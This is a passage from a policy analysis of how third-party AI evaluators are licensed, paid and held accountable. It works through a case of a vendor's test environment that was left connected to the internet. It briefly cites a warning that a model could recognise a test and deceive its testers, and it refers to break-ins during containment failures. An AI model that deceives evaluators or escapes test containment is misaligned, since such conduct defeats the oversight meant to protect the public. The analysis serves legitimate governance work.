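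A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had already reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record every fault they find in a developer but little reason to admit their own mistakes, because the exception doesn't apply if the verifier's methods were at fault. The bill requires a verifier to report when an earlier finding no longer holds, and that report could become the evidence for revoking its licence. Losing the licence could do far more harm than losing one client to a company that only does verification. Regulators could reduce the problem by counting a prompt admission in the verifier's favour, but the bill doesn't tell them to.

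*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom-linked opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared verification under an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act to a crash test. The Act now defines an assessment more as an inspection of the company, in which the verifier reviews the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to known risks. The verifier may use hands-on tests as evidence and could hire a specialist such as Irregular to run them.

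Anthropic's leaked draft would also require outside evaluations, but evaluators would certify themselves instead of being licensed. Hashim pointed out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The worry about rating agencies is much the same, and self-certification would remove the main check on this kind of competition.

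Anthropic had asked for more only a few months earlier. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, recommended that governments publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. Anthropic also wanted evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". But the draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so states might not be able to add what it left out.

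Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both let developers pay their evaluators. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to the firms that would audit large developers' compliance each year, and bars those firms and the developers from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to later regulations.

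A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to stop developers from evaluating their own work, and pointed out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies do pay the firm that decides, as KPMG's clients did, and the bill would set up a similar arrangement for developers.

### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, on the terms of an independent evaluation. METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce were among the first to use it. On 18 September, the day Google's case became public, the Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

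The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to accept five conditions. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish findings after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details, and to speak directly to the developer's board. They should have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of senior employees doing similar work.

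Some signatories lead organisations that could win this work, so the letter partly reflects what suppliers want from their customers. Several of the conditions would still be expensive for those organisations. The ban on other significant business would exclude an evaluator that also sells the developer security software or help with training, which could affect both Irregular and Apollo.

The letter asks evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and to investigate significant incidents of real-world harm. None of its five conditions expressly requires evaluators to report their own failures, which is strange given that the letter appeared at the end of that summer. Perhaps the drafters thought that openness about methods covered this.

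Miles Brundage, one of the signatories, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI wants private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to check developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. It has proposed a scale of assurance levels, from a single audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale would help readers judge how much an audit could have caught. Someone would still have to check the auditors. AVERI's Nat Purser has criticised Anthropic's draft for creating a regime that can't evolve.

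### Should insurers choose the evaluators?

LawAI's main objection to licensed verifiers is that the developer would still choose and pay its own verifier. A licence sets a minimum standard, but above that minimum a verifier still gains business by being easy to work with. Supporters can reply that the government may revoke a lax verifier's licence, but laxness may not show for years, because a badly checked model can go a long time without causing a catastrophe.

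LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay if a model did damage and would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a reason to want an accurate evaluation even when the developer preferred a flattering one. It could charge a careless developer more, insist on safeguards or refuse coverage.

LawAI illustrates a further advantage with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses around it, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than any one owner does. The same is true when developers share an evaluation vendor. Suppose a fault at the vendor would lead to a $1 million claim against each of four developers, and a $2 million inspection would prevent it. No single developer would pay for the inspection, but an insurer covering all four would save $4 million in claims.

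But insurers may not want the business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policy terms that exclude AI, and notes that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of losses. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to collect incident data and prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also wants governments to license verification organisations, so it treats insurance and verification as complementary. An insurer without technical staff would have to hire an evaluator.

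Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discussed a scheme that would make each developer partly responsible for its rivals' catastrophic failures, which might lead them to form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Each member would have a reason to monitor the others, but rivals might find it hard to share their test logs.

Insurance could also make the public record less complete, since policies often restrict what the customer may admit. An insurer wants to know about a failure early, but it rarely benefits from the details being published.

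### Would licensing protect incumbents or bad methods?

Licensing usually favours organisations that can afford the administrative costs. Frontier evaluation already has few sellers, and a demanding licence could leave it with fewer. Connecticut's limit of five is an example, though five might be plenty for a pilot. The FRONTIER Act's independence test creates a different problem, because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models gained it mainly by working with developers.

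The bill reduces the risk in two ways. A licensed verifier may give part of an assessment to an unlicensed specialist. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on barriers to entry and verifiers' independence. Neither measure would help much if only one or two organisations qualified at the start.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry pushback against the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the bill. Developers have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but protecting sensitive data is a real problem, as METR's exposed database showed.

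The worry about immature methods seems better founded. A certificate may persuade people that a test is reliable before anyone knows whether it is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time, which can make their work less rigorous. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model able to recognise a test and deceive its testers could behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards. Accreditation based on an evaluator's paperwork would not solve either problem.

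However, the objection is much weaker for the failures of 2026. Engineers know how to check whether a computer can reach the internet, keep logs, monitor a test while it runs and maintain a list of emergency contacts, even if scientists may not know how to prove that a model is safe. An accrediting body could therefore begin with containment and incident handling, and leave the validity of the scores for later. It would need to state plainly on the certificate that the scores are not covered, or buyers might take proof of safe testing as proof of accurate results.

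### Changing who pays

Payment reforms are meant to keep an evaluator's next contract from depending on whether it pleased the developer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares several ways of developing tests. Government institutes offer independence and can use classified information, but they are expensive and do little to build a private market. Grants to outside groups encourage experimentation but allow less control over quality. The memo recommends a mix of approaches, along with accreditation and help connecting evaluators with developers.

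A pooled fund would collect money from all developers and pay the evaluators. Its effect depends heavily on whether developers can leave. Suppose four developers contribute equally and one withdraws over a critical report. The evaluator that wrote the report could lose a quarter of its income, as it would if it lost one of four equal clients. But every other evaluator would lose a quarter too, so the developer couldn't single out its critic. If the law made contributions compulsory, the developer couldn't threaten to withdraw.

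Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. It could also limit how many developers one faulty vendor affects. If each of four developers were randomly assigned one of three equally qualified vendors, the chance that all four would get the same vendor would be 1 in 27. If one of the vendors were faulty, it would test 1.3 of the developers on average. But if officials reassigned vendors at random for every new model, each developer would have about an 80% chance of getting the faulty vendor at least once in four releases. Random assignment would also be impossible in a speciality with only one vendor.

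Under all of these reforms, the developer still controls the model. One expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Even a generously funded evaluator can't do its job if the developer stops cooperating. Pooled funding would therefore need to come with a legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers.

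### What the proposals would have done at Irregular

The table applies each proposal to the open internet connection, and assumes that it had been in force since the start of 2026.

| Proposal | Prevented the fault? | Revealed it sooner? | Produced a full count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 | Possibly, with added network checks | Perhaps | For the accrediting body at most |
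| FRONTIER Act licensing | Probably not | Perhaps, through a developer's verifier | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | Unlikely | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Possibly | Perhaps | No |
| Embedded evaluators or AVERI's audits | Possibly | Quite likely | Only for each developer separately |
| Compulsory insurance | Possibly | Perhaps | For a shared insurer, not the public |
| Pooled fund that commissions tests | Unlikely by itself | Perhaps | Yes, if the fund could publish |

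Accreditation is the most direct way to prevent such a fault. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to verify its equipment before using it. If an accrediting body treated the simulated network as equipment, Irregular would have had to show that a supposedly offline machine was offline. Assessors would have been less useful for catching the fault later. It lasted about six months, so a yearly visit on a random date would have had roughly an even chance of falling in that period. If the assessors then examined one test environment in five, their overall chance of examining the faulty one while the fault was present would have been about 10%.

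Once the fault was known, Irregular would have had to search its old runs, including those from January, under the duty to assess earlier results. It might have had to show the accrediting body its total, but confidentiality would probably have kept that total from everyone else.

The FRONTIER Act would not have covered Irregular because a vendor that developers hire directly needs no licence. The law would also have been slow to take effect. If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, the department would have had until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Even if it had licensed the first verifier that day, developers could have waited until mid-2028 to hire one.

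A short provision in Anthropic's June framework fits the case better than either bill. It would require any outsider with privileged access to a model, such as access to a version with reduced safeguards, to maintain security in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. That would have covered Irregular whether or not it held a licence. The provision seems aimed mainly at stolen or misused access, but a sensible regulator would read it as also requiring the outsider to keep the model inside its test. Anthropic published it about a month before discovering that its own vendor had failed to keep a model contained in this way.

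Embedded evaluators would have had the best chance of finding the fault early, because Anthropic's transcripts had contained the evidence since January. But they would have found it only if they had checked the transcripts, which Anthropic's staff also had and didn't check. An evaluator inside Anthropic also couldn't have counted the break-ins at Google.

A pooled fund would have been better placed to count all the failures. If the fund had hired Irregular to test all four developers' models, Irregular would have had only one customer to notify, and the fund could have published a total without waiting for Meta or Google to speak first. The fund's rules would have to require publication, because its managers might have been embarrassed at having chosen the vendor. As a single buyer, the fund would also have great power over every evaluator it paid, and a vendor afraid of losing its only customer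 might be slower to admit failures than Irregular was with four.
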